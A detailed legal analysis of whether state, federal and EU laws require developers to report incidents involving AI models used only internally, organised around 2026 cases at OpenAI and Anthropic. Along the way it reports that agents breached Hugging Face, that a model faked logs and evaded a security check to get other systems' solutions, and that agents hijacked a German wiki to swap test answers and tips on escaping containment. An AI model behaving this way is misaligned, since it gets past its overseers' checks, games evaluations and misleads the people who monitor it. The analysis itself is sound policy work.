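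The state has not published its reasoning. In the exchange with Snow, Bauer-Kahan listed the computing and revenue thresholds and the harm thresholds of 50 people and a billion dollars, but neither of them mentioned deception. Snow testified more than two weeks before OpenAI's technical report came out, and before METR's finding about faked logs became public. An OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it does not explain why this incident did not meet the deception test. At the hearing, OpenAI's Lindsay declined to classify the incident under the law because the company had not finished its investigation.

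According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government bodies about the breach. Nothing public suggests that SB 53 required it to do so. After the news broke, California's attorney general announced an investigation, and Alabama's sent OpenAI a subpoena.

There is less evidence about the paused model. OpenAI's post mentions no report to any regulator, and none came to light at the hearing. OpenAI could still have filed one confidentially, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records law. The annual report that OES must produce from 2027 may at least show whether developers have filed any.

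Voluntary disclosure worked reasonably well in the Hugging Face case, partly because the victim had already gone public, but states cannot count on it. Mission Local cites a Reuters report that tied OpenAI to a previously undisclosed hijacking of a German website by autonomous agents in May. Companies also control what outsiders may examine. OpenAI limited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to an 18-day period beginning on 26 June, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to assess how effective OpenAI's safeguards were.

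The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026) reports that, since the breach, OpenAI has asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. The law's incident reporting duty already covers a model in evaluation if the model is above the computing threshold. On the state's reading, the breach fell outside that duty because it was not one of the events the law lists. Extending the law to earlier stages would not have made the breach reportable unless legislators also changed the list.

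### New York

New York's RAISE Act becomes enforceable on 1 January 2027, so it applied to neither OpenAI event. According to Arnold and Llerena, it defines a critical safety incident the same way SB 53 does. It also defines "deploy" as giving a third party access. As in California, an incident report must state whether the incident was associated with internal use.

New York's law differs from California's mainly in its reporting deadline. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) gives the deadline as 72 hours, a fifth of the time California allows. The duty applies to all frontier developers, although the article's title mentions only the biggest. Kwon and Casper add that New York has the same 24-hour rule as California for an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

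A short deadline is useful when a model may still be active on someone else's network, but it doesn't apply to an event outside the definition. If the Hugging Face breach had happened in 2027, OpenAI could have made the same arguments in New York as in California, with less time to prepare them. The short deadline may even encourage a developer to put off deciding that an event qualifies, since its lawyers will have only three days to act after that decision.

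New York also requires large frontier developers to register with a new office in its Department of Financial Services. The office opened its portal on 10 November 2026. According to Kwon and Casper, developers must file before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state, and renew every two years. The register at least lets officials ask a company that has reported nothing whether any incidents have occurred.

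The Act's geographical limit could matter more for internal use than for released models. It covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York". A released model will almost certainly have users there. An internal-only model that a company trains, runs and uses entirely in California might not be covered, but it might be if even one engineer used it from a Manhattan office. Companies with New York staff therefore have a reason to record where employees use unreleased models.

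New York, like California, exempts incident reports from its public records law, but it does not match California's whistleblower protections. This is a weakness for events that only employees can see, and New York's faster reporting deadline does not make up for it.

Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York's attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The unit will be able to punish a company for failing to report an incident only if it finds out that the incident happened.

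### Illinois and other states

Illinois has enacted SB 315, which Chip Dispatch lists as starting in 2027. It also adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident, so the same three categories require harm and the same doubts apply to deception. The Next Web describes the New York and Illinois laws as having stronger requirements than California's, but neither law widens the set of reportable events.

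Copying the definition lets a developer apply one test in three states, and an interpretation that one state publishes will carry weight in the others. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, defends mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good argument for requiring companies to disclose information instead of telling them how to build models, but a weaker one for the incident rules, which so far have not required a company to disclose either of the events from which the states would have learned most.

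Because of the copying, all three states' laws have the same gap. If California's narrow reading of the breach prevails, officials in New York and Illinois will probably follow it, and bills in other states may repeat the language. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, groups the three laws with bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as signs of an emerging consensus built around published safety frameworks.

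Reports filed in one state may also not reach officials in others. Arnold and Llerena criticise some state laws, such as Illinois's, for restricting how officials can share what they learn from companies' assessments of internal use. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states share confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators.

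### The proposed federal law

Unlike the state laws, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in Congress in September 2025, relies on evaluation by the Department of Energy before a company deploys a model. In their comparison of incident-reporting rules, Kwon and Casper describe duties in the EU, California and New York but none in the federal bill.

The bill defines "deploy" as releasing a system or providing access to it "outside the custody of the developer". When employees use a model on company servers, it stays in the developer's custody, so their use is not deployment. But the bill defines a covered developer more broadly, to include anyone developing advanced AI for use in interstate or foreign commerce. That could include a company that builds a model only to automate its own research. Such a company would have to give the department its code, training data and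 model weights on request.

The bill would be hard to enforce against a company that uses its models only internally. It prohibits noncompliant developers from deploying, which doesn't affect a company that never deploys. Officials also can't easily request material about a model they haven't heard of. Kwon and Casper conclude that a company could run a powerful internal system for years, in technical violation of the duty to take part, and be exposed only by a whistleblower or an eventual release.

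The bill would have given the government no notice of either event in July 2026. OpenAI had not released the prototype that led the attack on Hugging Face, even though the prototype's actions reached well beyond the company. The paused model was also still in OpenAI's custody. Officials could have requested information about both models if they already knew the models existed, but they learned of the prototype from the public disclosure of the breach.

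A federal law could eventually replace reporting to the states. SB 53 allows OES to designate a federal rule that developers may follow instead, if its standards for reporting critical safety incidents are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. The rule need not require developers to send reports to California. But it would be hard for OES to designate the evaluation bill unless the bill included a duty to report incidents, and a federal duty that began only at release would be weaker than SB 53 for models that only staff use.

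## Does the EU AI Act cover a model that only staff use?

The EU's AI Act probably covers a powerful model that a developer's staff use in the Union, even if the developer never releases it. No court has decided the point, and the case for coverage is much weaker when all the staff are outside the Union. Unlike SB 53, the Act has no provision that expressly covers internal use, so the answer depends on definitions that lawmakers borrowed from product safety law and on a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede an EU law's articles.

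Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models (the EU's most heavily regulated category of general-purpose models) to report serious incidents. If the Act does not cover a model that only staff use, its developer has no duty under that article, however serious the incident.

### Models and systems

The AI Act regulates AI models and AI systems separately. Recital 97 describes a model as an essential component of a system that needs further parts, such as a user interface, before it becomes a system itself. Article 3(1) defines a system as machine-based, able to work with some autonomy, and able to infer from its input how to generate outputs such as content or decisions. When Anthropic's staff wrote code with Claude Mythos Preview, the model was the trained weights, and the system also included the coding tool, its permissions and the machines it could reach.

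Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose model as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform many distinct tasks, and can be built into many different systems. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a rule of thumb that a model that generates language probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 computing operations. Above 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk. The threshold in California's SB 53 is ten times that, so any language model large enough for SB 53 is well above the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

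Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to providers that place an AI system on the market or put one into service. For general-purpose models, it mentions only placing on the market. A company can therefore bring a system under the Act by using it, but on a literal reading, using a model does not bring the model under the Act.

The Article 55 duties apply to models. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from early 2025, explains that the rules for systems depend on what people use the system for. The Act may cover an internal coding agent as a system but impose few duties on its developer for that system. So a developer could concede that the Act covers its internal system and still deny that it has to report anything about the model inside.

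### Four routes to coverage

Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, finds four ways Article 2(1) might cover a model that only staff use. Three of them apply only to AI systems, so a further argument is needed to apply them to the model.

The most direct route to coverage under the Act is that a company puts its own system into service. Article 3(11) defines this as supplying a system for first use, either to a deployer or "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose". Pistillo argues that a developer does this when it gives staff in the Union access to an internal system. The definition of a system does not depend on whether its users are customers or employees, and the Act applies to both foreign and European providers.

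The main weakness is that the meaning of "in the Union" is unclear here. An engineer in Dublin may use a system that runs on servers in Texas. According to the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules, a product is put into service when an end user first uses it within the Union, which suggests that the engineer's location counts. "Intended purpose" could also be a problem, because Article 3(12) ties it to what the provider specifies in instructions, sales material and technical documentation. An experimental tool that spreads between teams may have none of these.

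Pistillo also considers whether internal use could count as placing on the market. Article 3(9) defines this as first making a system or general-purpose model available on the Union market. Article 3(10) defines making available as supply for distribution or use on that market "in the course of a commercial activity", whether paid or free. The Blue Guide describes commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context, and a 2023 EU regulation includes use in a trader's own business. If those definitions also apply to the AI Act, a company that gives its staff in the Union a model for their work has placed it on the market. This is the only route by which the Act could cover a model directly.

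Pistillo has good reason to doubt this reading. Few people would say that a company had marketed a tool that only its own staff used. Article 3(11) refers to use "in the Union" and Article 3(10) to use "on the Union market", which suggests that lawmakers meant different things by the two phrases. If business use inside a company were enough, the separate category of putting into service would add very little. Pistillo cites the Commission's guidelines in support, because their examples of market placement include a model used for "internal processes". But Pistillo leaves out conditions attached to that example, and most of the argument depends on them.

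The Act can also apply to a company because it uses an AI system. Article 2(1)(b) covers deployers established or located in the Union, and Article 3(4) defines a deployer as a person or body using an AI system under its authority. A company that uses its own system is therefore a deployer. Under SB 53, by contrast, a developer deploys a model only by giving outsiders access.

Article 55 binds providers, not deployers. It is also unclear who the deployer would be when an American company has a few employees in Europe. Pistillo suggests that the employees could qualify, but they use the system under their employer's authority, and it would be strange to put the duties on them instead of the company.

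The remaining route is Article 2(1)(c), which applies the Act to providers and deployers outside the Union when their AI system's output is used in the Union. Pistillo gives the example of a company that automates AI research abroad and sends the results to its European staff, who use them. If one research memo sent to Paris is enough, the Act covers almost every internal AI system in a multinational company, and a court may hesitate to read the article that broadly. A company can also easily avoid this route, at least on paper, by no longer sending the results.

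### The objections

The most obvious objection is that the Act's rules for general-purpose models start to apply only when a model is placed on the market. The wording of Article 2(1)(a) supports this, as does Recital 97, under which these obligations should apply once a model is on the market. Zhang Ying makes this argument in Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary on the Commission's first requests for information from AI developers. Zhang reads together the definitions of a general-purpose model, a provider and placing on the market, and concludes that the duties on documentation, testing and incident reports apply only if a company has placed the model on the market. The commentary calls this a structural gap, which arose because lawmakers had in mind a finished model rather than one still in development.

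Article 3(63) is a harder obstacle because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes any model used for research, development or prototyping before it reaches the market. Much internal use looks like research or development. If the exclusion applies, the model is not legally a general-purpose model, so it cannot be a systemic-risk model either, whatever its size or abilities.

The exclusion may be narrower than it looks, because Recital 97 limits it to models used for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping. A model that also drafts contracts, or monitors a change to live systems for errors as one of Anthropic's models did, has other purposes. But the article itself does not include the word "sole", and a developer would rely on that wording.

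The word "before" also causes a problem, because it fits a model awaiting release but doesn't clearly fit one meant only for internal use. The wording would let a court hold that an internal-only model stays in the excluded stage permanently, which would exempt some of the most capable models. It would also let a court hold that the exclusion was never meant for models with no planned release.

Article 2(6) exempts systems and models, and their output, if developers built them "specifically" for scientific research and development and put them into service for that "sole" purpose. AI companies describe much of what they do as research, so this could be a large exemption. Pistillo reads it narrowly, and the text mostly supports that reading, because the two quoted words exclude a general model that researchers use. Recital 25 adds that any other system used to conduct research should remain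 subject to the Act, and it distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research. An unreleased general-purpose model would not qualify just because a mathematician used it to prove a theorem. The developer would have to show that it had built the model for scientific research and used it for nothing else.

The word "scientific" is harder to define. Pistillo borrows a test from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which treats work as scientific research when it takes place under controlled conditions and involves less than one tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, small laboratory studies of AI would be exempt. Pistillo's examples are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can study the failure, and models built to help researchers understand how neural networks compute. Work to improve a company's training methods or its use of chips would be product-oriented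 and therefore covered.

The analogy is weakest on scale. As Pistillo concedes, the Large Hadron Collider is science on an enormous scale, and the EU's data protection law treats scientific research as a broad category that includes technological development and privately funded work. Purpose is also hard to apply as a test, because a discovery about how models learn may end up in next year's product. A developer that built a model only to automate AI research would have a serious argument under Article 2(6), but the argument would probably fail if the aim was to build better models for sale.

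Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity on systems or models before a provider places them on the market or puts them into service. Pistillo points out that this exclusion concerns work done on a model rather than work done with it, which weakens the case for treating internal use as a test phase. Once staff start to use a system for real work, the provider has arguably put it into service, and the exclusion ends. Recital 25 supports this reading, since under it the Act applies when a system goes into service as a result of the research.

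The exemption in Article 2(8) therefore covers evaluation more clearly than internal use. It is unclear how much of training it covers, and the line between exempt and non-exempt activity will be hard to draw when a company trains, tests and uses versions of one model in the same week, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

### The argument from Recital 97

Pistillo's main reply to the objections depends on a sentence in Recital 97, under which a general-purpose model "should be considered to be placed on the market" when its provider builds it into the provider's own system and puts that system into service or makes it available on the market. Pistillo argues that a model is of little use to staff until the company connects it to tools, data and permissions, which makes it part of a system. On this argument, the company puts that system into service for its own use when it gives staff in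 the Union the system for their work. The recital then treats the model inside as though the company had marketed it, so the rules for models apply.

Kwon and Casper accept this argument and conclude that the Act would cover most general-purpose models that companies use operationally. Pistillo adds that it would be perverse to cover internal systems but not the general-purpose models inside them, because the Act would then regulate a company's use of a narrow, less capable AI tool but leave its use of its most powerful model unregulated.

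But the next sentence of the recital supports the opposite reading. It says the obligations for models should "in any case" not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes, provided that the processes are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo mentions this carve-out only in a footnote and does not test the argument against it. The carve-out is the best textual support for a developer who claims that its internal use is exempt. The drafters evidently expected companies to use their own models internally and wanted to exempt at least some of that use.

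The next sentence also supports Pistillo. It says that systemic-risk models, because of their potentially serious effects, "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The most natural reading is that this is an exception to the carve-out. On that reading, a company may use an ordinary general-purpose model for minor internal tasks without following the rules for models, but it may not use a systemic-risk model that way. The Commission's questions and answers from early 2025 adopt this reading. The last of their three conditions for the carve-out is that the model does not pose systemic risk.

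A developer could reply that "relevant" limits the sentence. On that reading, systemic-risk models must follow the rules that apply to them, and no rules apply to a model that the Act does not cover. The developer could also argue from Article 3(63) that an excluded research model never becomes a systemic-risk model. That argument is stronger for a model that staff only study than for one they rely on for work, because the recital limits the exclusion with the words "sole purpose".

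The deeper problem is that a recital does not have the force of an article. Pistillo cites an EU Court of Justice ruling that a recital may help to interpret a rule. But in the same memorandum, Pistillo rejects a broad reading of Recital 109, which seems to exempt anyone who uses models for scientific research, because a recital cannot depart from the articles. A developer could use the same argument against Recital 97. Article 3(9) applies only if a company makes a model available on the Union market, and a recital cannot make internal use count as market availability if the article does not allow it.

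Pistillo could answer that Recital 97 explains how Article 3(9) applies to a model inside a system and does not contradict it. That is plausible, since without such a rule a company could sell a chatbot and claim that it had never marketed the model inside. It is less clear that the rule should extend to a chatbot that only employees use. But the recital mentions systems put into service as well as those made available on the market, and Article 3(11) defines "putting into service" to include a company's own use. A court that read both texts literally would probably agree with Pistillo.

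Kwon and Casper treat an internal model as placed on the market when they ask whether the Act covers it, but then assume that the detailed reports due at market placement are not due for internal-only models. These positions are hard to reconcile. If building a model into an internal system counts as market placement, the developer should owe the detailed report as well. Pistillo's reading would therefore require more than incident reports, which may make the Commission more cautious about adopting it.

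### What the Commission's guidelines add

The Commission published its guidelines in July 2025, two weeks before the rules for general-purpose models took effect. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. They list ways a company can place a model on the market, such as offering it through a chatbot, an app or a cloud service. The last example is using a model for internal processes, which counts if those processes are essential to something the company provides to outsiders or if they affect people's rights in the Union.

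The recital exempts an internal process only if it is not essential and does not affect people's rights. In the guidelines' example, using a model in a process that either is essential or affects people's rights counts as placing it on the market. So the Commission accepts that purely internal use can sometimes count as placing a model on the market, a broader reading than the words would ordinarily suggest. But it has not said that internal use always counts.

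Much then depends on the meaning of "essential", which the guidelines do not define. According to Kwon and Casper, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei reported that AI had written about 90% of the company's internal code. If some of that code runs the service that customers pay for, the process of writing it looks essential. But the company could argue that no particular unreleased model is essential, because engineers could switch to the previous one without customers noticing. The case is weaker for research on a future product, which may be essential to next year's service but not to any service the company offers today.

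The rights half of the test could matter more in departments outside AI research. A personnel office that uses an unreleased model to compare job applicants in the Union clearly affects their rights. Using a model to tune chip usage does not clearly affect anyone's rights, although that model may be more dangerous. Neither half of the test measures how likely a model is to escape control or cause a disaster, so for systemic-risk models the test would be a poor substitute for the recital's "always".

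The example's omission of systemic risk is therefore significant. The earlier questions and answers explicitly excluded systemic-risk models from the carve-out. The guidelines neither repeat nor withdraw that position, and the European Commission gives the same two-part test in its later questions and answers on the guidelines. The drafters may have thought the recital was clear enough, or the Commission may have wanted to keep some discretion.

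Elsewhere, the guidelines repeat the recital's rule on building a model into one's own system but leave out the exception. An official could cite that passage to argue that internal use is covered, and a developer could cite the list of examples to argue that it isn't. Neither could treat the guidelines as conclusive, because they call for a case-by-case assessment.

### A pre-release model that the developer later sells in the EU

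If staff use a model for six weeks and the company then sells access to it in the EU, the Act covers the model from the day of sale, because the company has then placed it on the market. The best argument that the Act also covers the previous six weeks does not depend on whether internal use counts as putting the model into service.

The Commission considers that a model's lifecycle starts with its large pre-training run, the main stage in which it gains general abilities. Everything the provider later does to develop the model, before or after placing it on the market, belongs to the same lifecycle, and the provider must assess systemic risk throughout. So an early snapshot that staff use in March counts as the same model that customers get in May. A provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the 10^25 threshold, which can be before training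 ends.

This is hard to reconcile with Article 2(8) and with the recital's statement that obligations apply once a model is on the market. The early questions and answers acknowledge the tension but say that some duties concern the development of models intended for the market. They cite Article 55, which refers to risks from development. On this view, the Act covers the internal period because the developer plans to release the model.

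However, a developer that cancels a planned release after an alarming incident can argue that it never became the model's provider, because the definition of a provider of a general-purpose model requires placing the model on the market. If that argument succeeded, the company would have fewer duties for a model it found too dangerous to sell than for one it thought safe. A regulator would want to avoid that result, but the Commission's published reasoning about the development phase does not clearly rule it out.

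Giving a few outside partners access to a model can place it on the Union market before its general release. Article 3(10) does not set a minimum number of customers, and the supply can be free. If one of the partners that got Mythos Preview was a company in the Union that used it for its own security work, Anthropic very likely placed the model on the Union market when it gave that company access.

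The Commission's broad idea of a model would also bring some internal-only versions under the Act, a point Pistillo does not discuss. Developers often keep a version with fewer safeguards for their own researchers. If that version comes from the same pre-training run as a model already on sale in the Union, the Commission would treat the two as one model, which the company has already placed on the market. The Act would then cover the internal version wherever the staff worked, without any argument about own use. A developer could avoid this only for a model with its own pre-training run.

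### An internal-only model that staff use in an EU office

Pistillo's argument matters most for a new model that is used only internally. Suppose a developer trains a model from scratch with well over 10^25 operations and gives it to engineers worldwide, including some in Dublin, as a coding agent. The company has no plans to release the model.

The agent is an AI system that the Dublin staff use for the work the company intended. That closely fits Article 3(11), so the company has probably put the system into service in the Union. Article 2(8) no longer applies, because the engineers are using the system, not testing it. Article 2(6) does not apply to a general coding agent.

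The rules for models may also apply. Under Recital 97, building the model into the agent counts as placing it on the market, and the exception for internal processes should not cover a systemic-risk model. This seems to be the better reading, and the Commission gave it in early 2025. Under the guidelines' example alone, the result would depend on whether the engineers' work was essential to a service for customers or affected the rights of people in the Union.

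The developer's best defence is Article 3(63). The developer would argue that engineers who build AI products are doing research and development, and that the company has marketed nothing. This defence is reasonable if the Dublin office uses the model only for that work. It gets weaker as more departments use the model, because a model also used to answer personnel queries or draft contracts is hard to describe as a research tool.

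The carve-out would probably cover a smaller model. If a company trained a model with 10^24 operations and used it to summarise meetings, the model would be general-purpose but presumably without systemic risk. The carve-out would then apply, as seems to have been intended, and the company would have no duties as a model provider.

### An internal-only model that staff use only in California

If the same company restricts the agent to its Californian offices, most of the argument for coverage disappears. The company has not put the system into service under Article 3(11), because it has not supplied it for its own use in the Union. Recital 97 then does not apply, because the model is not part of a system that the company has marketed or put into service in the Union. The company's European staff are not deployers, since they do not use the system.

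The Act could still apply through the model's output. Californian staff may send research results to colleagues in Europe, or the agent may write code that becomes part of a product Europeans use. Output in the ordinary sense would then be in use in the Union, and Article 2(1)(c) would cover the company as the provider or deployer of an AI system. But Article 55 applies only to providers of general-purpose models on the Union market, and the use of output there would not make the company one.

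Under a literal reading of the guidelines, a model that a company uses internally in California could count as placed on the market if the internal process is essential for providing a service, perhaps one with European customers. The guidelines' other examples of market placement refer to the Union market, but the example on internal processes mentions the Union only to describe the people whose rights are at stake. The guidelines require the examples to be interpreted in line with Articles 3(9) and 3(10), which both refer to the Union market, so a court would probably infer a geographical limit. Still, a developer that uses an internal-only model to help run a European service cannot be certain that keeping the model in California avoids placing it on the Union market.

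A separately trained model that staff use only in California is probably outside the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Developers could therefore avoid those rules simply by denying European employees access. The geographical limit in New York's law creates a similar gap. A model's abilities do not depend on where its users are, and a model with internet access can damage a European company from a server in California.

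### What courts and regulators have settled

Some points are clear from the Act's text. A developer that sells access to a general-purpose model in the Union has placed it on the market, wherever the developer is headquartered. A provider that uses its own system in the Union has put it into service. The Act exempts systems built and used only for scientific research, though people will disagree about which systems qualify.

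The European Commission holds that a model's lifecycle starts with pre-training, and that using a model for essential internal processes can count as placing it on the market. These views matter to a company that wants to avoid an investigation, but the Commission acknowledges that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The most important points for internal use are still open. No court has ruled on whether Recital 97 can turn internal use into market placement, or whether its closing statement on systemic-risk models overrides the carve-out. Courts also haven't decided how Article 3(63) applies to a model that will never reach the market, or when a tool hosted abroad is in use in the Union. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of Pistillo's memorandum, calls the question open, but also says the Act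 has a "clear-cut rule" that covers internal systems. For the models inside those systems, "open" is the more accurate description.

On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules. It can now request information and access to a model, require safety measures, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. But it says it prefers to start with technical dialogues with companies. Developers may therefore learn how the AI Office reads Recital 97 well before anyone else does.

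The summer's incidents may test this question. According to Huxiu, Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen confirmed on 29 August that the AI Office had sent formal requests for information to developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The requests reportedly concern systemic risk and follow incidents in which models broke into outside systems during tests. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described this as the first enforcement test of the rules. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents. The Commission's view of internal-only models can't be inferred from the requests, because the companies it named also sell models in Europe and are therefore already providers.

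In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) treats OpenAI's internal-only prototype from the Hugging Face breach as the case that raises this question, and warns companies not to assume that a model is out of scope because it stays in-house. That is sound advice, but the breach is an awkward test of the rules on internal use because OpenAI was evaluating the prototype, and the exclusions for research and testing apply most strongly to a model under evaluation. Article 2(8) would not exempt tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, if OpenAI had already released it in the Union. The AI Office could then pursue the incident through Sol without deciding whether the Act covers a model that only staff use.

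## Which events in internal use must be reported in the EU?

If the AI Act covers a model, its developer must report serious incidents that happen during its use, whether the users are employees or customers. But an incident is serious only if it leads to one of a few listed harms, so most of what goes wrong inside a company will not qualify. The Code of Practice adds fixed deadlines and a separate category for serious cybersecurity breaches. In 2026 OpenAI notified the EU of a breach that arose during testing, but it probably had no duty to report its best-documented failure involving employees' use of a model.

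### Article 55 and the definition of a serious incident

Article 55(1)(c) requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". The provider must also describe possible corrective measures and, where appropriate, inform national authorities. The article sets no deadline in days.

The Act's definition is in Article 3(49). A serious incident is an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system", in the words that the law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes in a client alert, that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

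- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of obligations under Union law that are intended to protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The word "indirectly" matters for internal use because any harm the model causes usually happens through an employee's actions. Suppose an internal agent writes faulty code, an engineer approves it, and a hospital's systems later fail because of it. The harm can still count, even though the engineer could have caught the mistake.

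These thresholds are much lower than most of California's. One death is enough, and property damage must be serious but need not approach $1 billion. The item on fundamental rights does not include the word "serious". An agent in a personnel department that exposed employees' medical records could infringe data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. Such a breach may be the easiest way for ordinary office use of an unreleased model to become reportable.

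The EU definition is narrower than California's in one respect, because it covers only events that lead to a listed harm. SB 53 can require a report when a model deceives its developer to subvert monitoring, even if nobody is hurt. In the EU, the same deception would not be a serious incident without a listed harm, and neither would a near miss. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends that mandatory regimes include near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.

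There is little official guidance on how severe an incident must be to count as "serious". In September 2025 the European Commission (2025) published draft guidance on serious incidents, but it covers Article 73, a separate duty for providers of high-risk AI systems, and expressly excludes Article 55. In November the Commission published a reporting template for systemic-risk models. The template helps a company that has already decided to report an incident, but deciding whether the incident must be reported is harder.

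### The deadlines in Commitment 9

Commitment 9 of the Code of Practice turns "without undue delay" into days. The time allowed for a first report depends on what the model was involved in:

| Event | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft or escape of model weights | 5 days |
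| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, infringement of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days |

The time limit for reporting starts when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to start it. The developer must then update its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and file a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

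The five-day category matters most for internal use, and it does not appear in the Act's definition. If an agent copied its weights to an outside server, a developer that had signed the Code would have five days to report it, even if nobody was injured and no property was damaged. In California, the same event would be reportable as a theft or loss of control only if someone died or was injured.

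But the Code is voluntary, so a developer that has not signed it could argue that a cyberattack is a serious incident only when it leads to one of the four results in Article 3(49). OpenAI cannot easily make that argument, because it signed the whole Code. It could still dispute whether a particular breach was "serious", a word the Code leaves open here too.

### Incidents before release

Commitment 9 covers serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", a phrase that Article 55(1)(c) does not contain. Since the Commission considers that a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, a signatory cannot refuse to report an incident merely because it happened before release. If Claude Mythos Preview had caused serious harm during its six weeks of internal use, and the Act covered the model, Anthropic would have had to report the harm then, without waiting until partners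 got access.

The phrase determines when the duty applies but not which models it covers. The Code is a voluntary way of complying with Article 55, so it cannot extend that article to a model outside the Act.

The Code treats detailed model reports differently from incident reports. Under Commitment 7, a developer gives the AI Office a report on the model, its evaluations and its safeguards by the time it places the model on the market. The report is due then because it is supposed to justify the developer's conclusion that the remaining risk is acceptable. An incident report is useful only if it arrives soon after the incident, whatever stage the model has reached.

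As a result, the AI Office could learn that a model had caused serious harm before receiving any description of the model's abilities or safeguards, and would then have to use its enforcement powers to ask for one. Martino Lena points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) that developers still partly decide what counts as safe and when they have tested enough. The AI Office may therefore get a complete set of documents and still not learn why a company thought an agent was safe to run.

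### OpenAI's paused model

The clearest case of staff use among the year's incidents involved a long-running model that OpenAI temporarily withdrew from its employees. None of the failures OpenAI described fits the EU definition. Nobody was hurt, no critical infrastructure failed, and the known consequences were a premature public posting and an attempt to obtain other systems' solutions. The five-day category is worth considering because the attempt involved evading a security check, but it is hard to call this a serious cybersecurity breach when OpenAI reported no compromised system or stolen data. OpenAI very probably did not have to report the incident, even if the Act covered the model, though a regulator could have learned a lot from it.

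### The German wiki

In spring 2026, agents built by OpenAI took over DseWiki, a dormant German-language site for programmers, and used it as a message board, writing about 18,000 posts. According to AFP's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026), the agents exchanged answers to test questions and advice on escaping the limits meant to contain them. Outside researchers published the discovery on 4 September.

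OpenAI has not publicly explained what the agents were for. The researchers told the news agency Reuters that OpenAI had probably given the agents demanding research questions and let them read the web but not post on it. In *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison similarly describes models in training that were working on "some sort of web research benchmark". A benchmark would also explain why the agents were swapping test answers.

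No account of the episode mentions an employee who wanted the answers for work. The agents were research agents in that they practised answering research questions, so the episode was almost certainly training or evaluation, not internal use. OpenAI could confirm this by publishing the task.

OpenAI itself classified the takeover differently, as a case of misalignment much like others it had shared before, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The company saw the takeover as a research finding, but it handled the Hugging Face breach under its procedures for security incidents. This choice can affect reporting, because researchers who study odd behaviour may not think of the legal deadlines that security staff expect. On 5 September OpenAI said that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting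 misalignment. The Next Web objected that OpenAI had signed one, the Code of Practice, but conceded that the takeover fits none of the Code's categories cleanly.

#### What OpenAI filed

News organisations disagree about whether OpenAI reported the wiki takeover. On 7 September, Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says* cited Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson. AFP quoted him as saying, "We have indeed received an incident report." On 18 September, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that OpenAI had notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face breach but not of the wiki takeover.

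Both accounts may come from the same remarks. Euractiv cites its earlier coverage of a Commission warning that incident reporting is "not just a tick-box", and Regnier used those words on 7 September. The short answer that AFP quoted does not name the incident, so Regnier could have meant the Hugging Face report. But Regnier was answering questions about the wiki, and Reuters and AFP both took the answer to be about it, so a filing about the wiki is more likely than not. Outsiders cannot check whether there was one, because incident reports go to authorities and not to the public.

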